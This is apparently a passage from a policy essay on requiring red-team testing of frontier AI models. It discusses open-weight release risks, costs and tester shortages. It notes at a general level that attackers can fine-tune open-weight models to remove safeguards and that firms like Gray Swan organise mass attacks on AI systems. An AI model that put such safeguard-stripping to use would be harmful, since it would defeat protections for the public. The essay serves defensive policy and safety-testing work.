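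A serious red team would instead modify the model as an attacker might and then measure what it can do. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025 and found, according to Bengio and colleagues, that versions fine-tuned for harm did not reach its high capability thresholds. This result applies only to the methods OpenAI tried. People will keep building better tools for an open-weight model after its release, so the developer needs a wider safety margin than for a closed model, which it could restrict later.

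If the red team finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, the developer has few ways to fix it, because attackers can remove safeguards added after training. Leaving harmful material out of the training data works better. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. But it may weaken useful abilities, and a developer that discovers the problem in the last week before release would have to retrain much of the model. The test therefore needs to come early enough to affect the choice of training data.

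Even if each new model adds little to the risk from those already available, a series of releases can raise the risk substantially. If ten successive models each raised the chance of a serious attack by 5%, the chance would end up about 63% higher than before the first. A reviewer should therefore compare the risk after a new release with the risk some years earlier, as well as with the risk just before the release.

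Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Researchers can study an open-weight model closely, and people can adapt it for languages and uses that large companies neglect or run it without sending private data to anyone else. For models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, those benefits may well outweigh the risks. A developer can also release a more capable model in stages, giving auditors full access first and then widening the group. This helps only if the developer is willing to stop before the last stage, because it can't take the model back after that.

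Tests of closed models can give some warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If a red team finds that a closed model can help a novice with a weapon, governments may have only months before an open-weight model can do the same. They could use that time to improve other defences, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

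### What the requirement costs

The most visible drawback of requiring red teaming is delay, and how much delay a rule causes depends partly on which changes need a full test. A rule that treated every change as a new release would impose the full delay many times a year for little benefit. It would make more sense to require a full test when a model gains significant new abilities, tools or access, and a shorter one otherwise.

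Good tests are also expensive. Canal told Axios that buying one previously unknown software flaw for a hacking test can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began. That is at most 1% of the training cost for a developer that spends $200 million on training, but 20% to 40% for a start-up that spends $5 million.

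Current laws mostly spare small developers by limiting their strictest duties to companies with large revenues or models that took enormous computing power to train. This is reasonable, but some less expensive models could be dangerous in a narrow field such as biology. A university that adapts a downloaded model for a minority language should not have to repeat the original developer's weapons tests unless its changes add an ability relevant to weapons. Governments could also reduce the burden by paying for shared test sets and secure laboratories, so that small companies don't have to build their own.

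More money will not immediately produce more qualified testers. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each model needs 20 business days of outside testing for each of the European code's four main risks. That is 80 team-months of work a year, or about seven teams working full time. A second round of testing before internal use would double that total. Staffing this work would be harder than the numbers make it seem, because virologists can't do hackers' work, several companies may want the same team in the same month, and some of the work requires a security clearance.

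Red-teaming work is already concentrated. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm whose platform lets about 15,000 people attack AI systems. The firm works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, and appears in 11 system cards for leading models. Co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan uses data from its human attackers to train an automated attacker and Cygnal, a product that blocks harmful requests and answers.

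Gray Swan's experience across companies is valuable because an attack that worked on one model may work on another. But a kind of attack that its testers tend to overlook could go unnoticed at six developers at once. Gray Swan also sells safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge them. If a law greatly increased demand for outside testing without bringing in new testers, more of the work would probably go to the few firms developers already trust. Developers could reserve part of each exercise for a team they haven't used before, which would bring in different methods and give new testers the experience they need to qualify.
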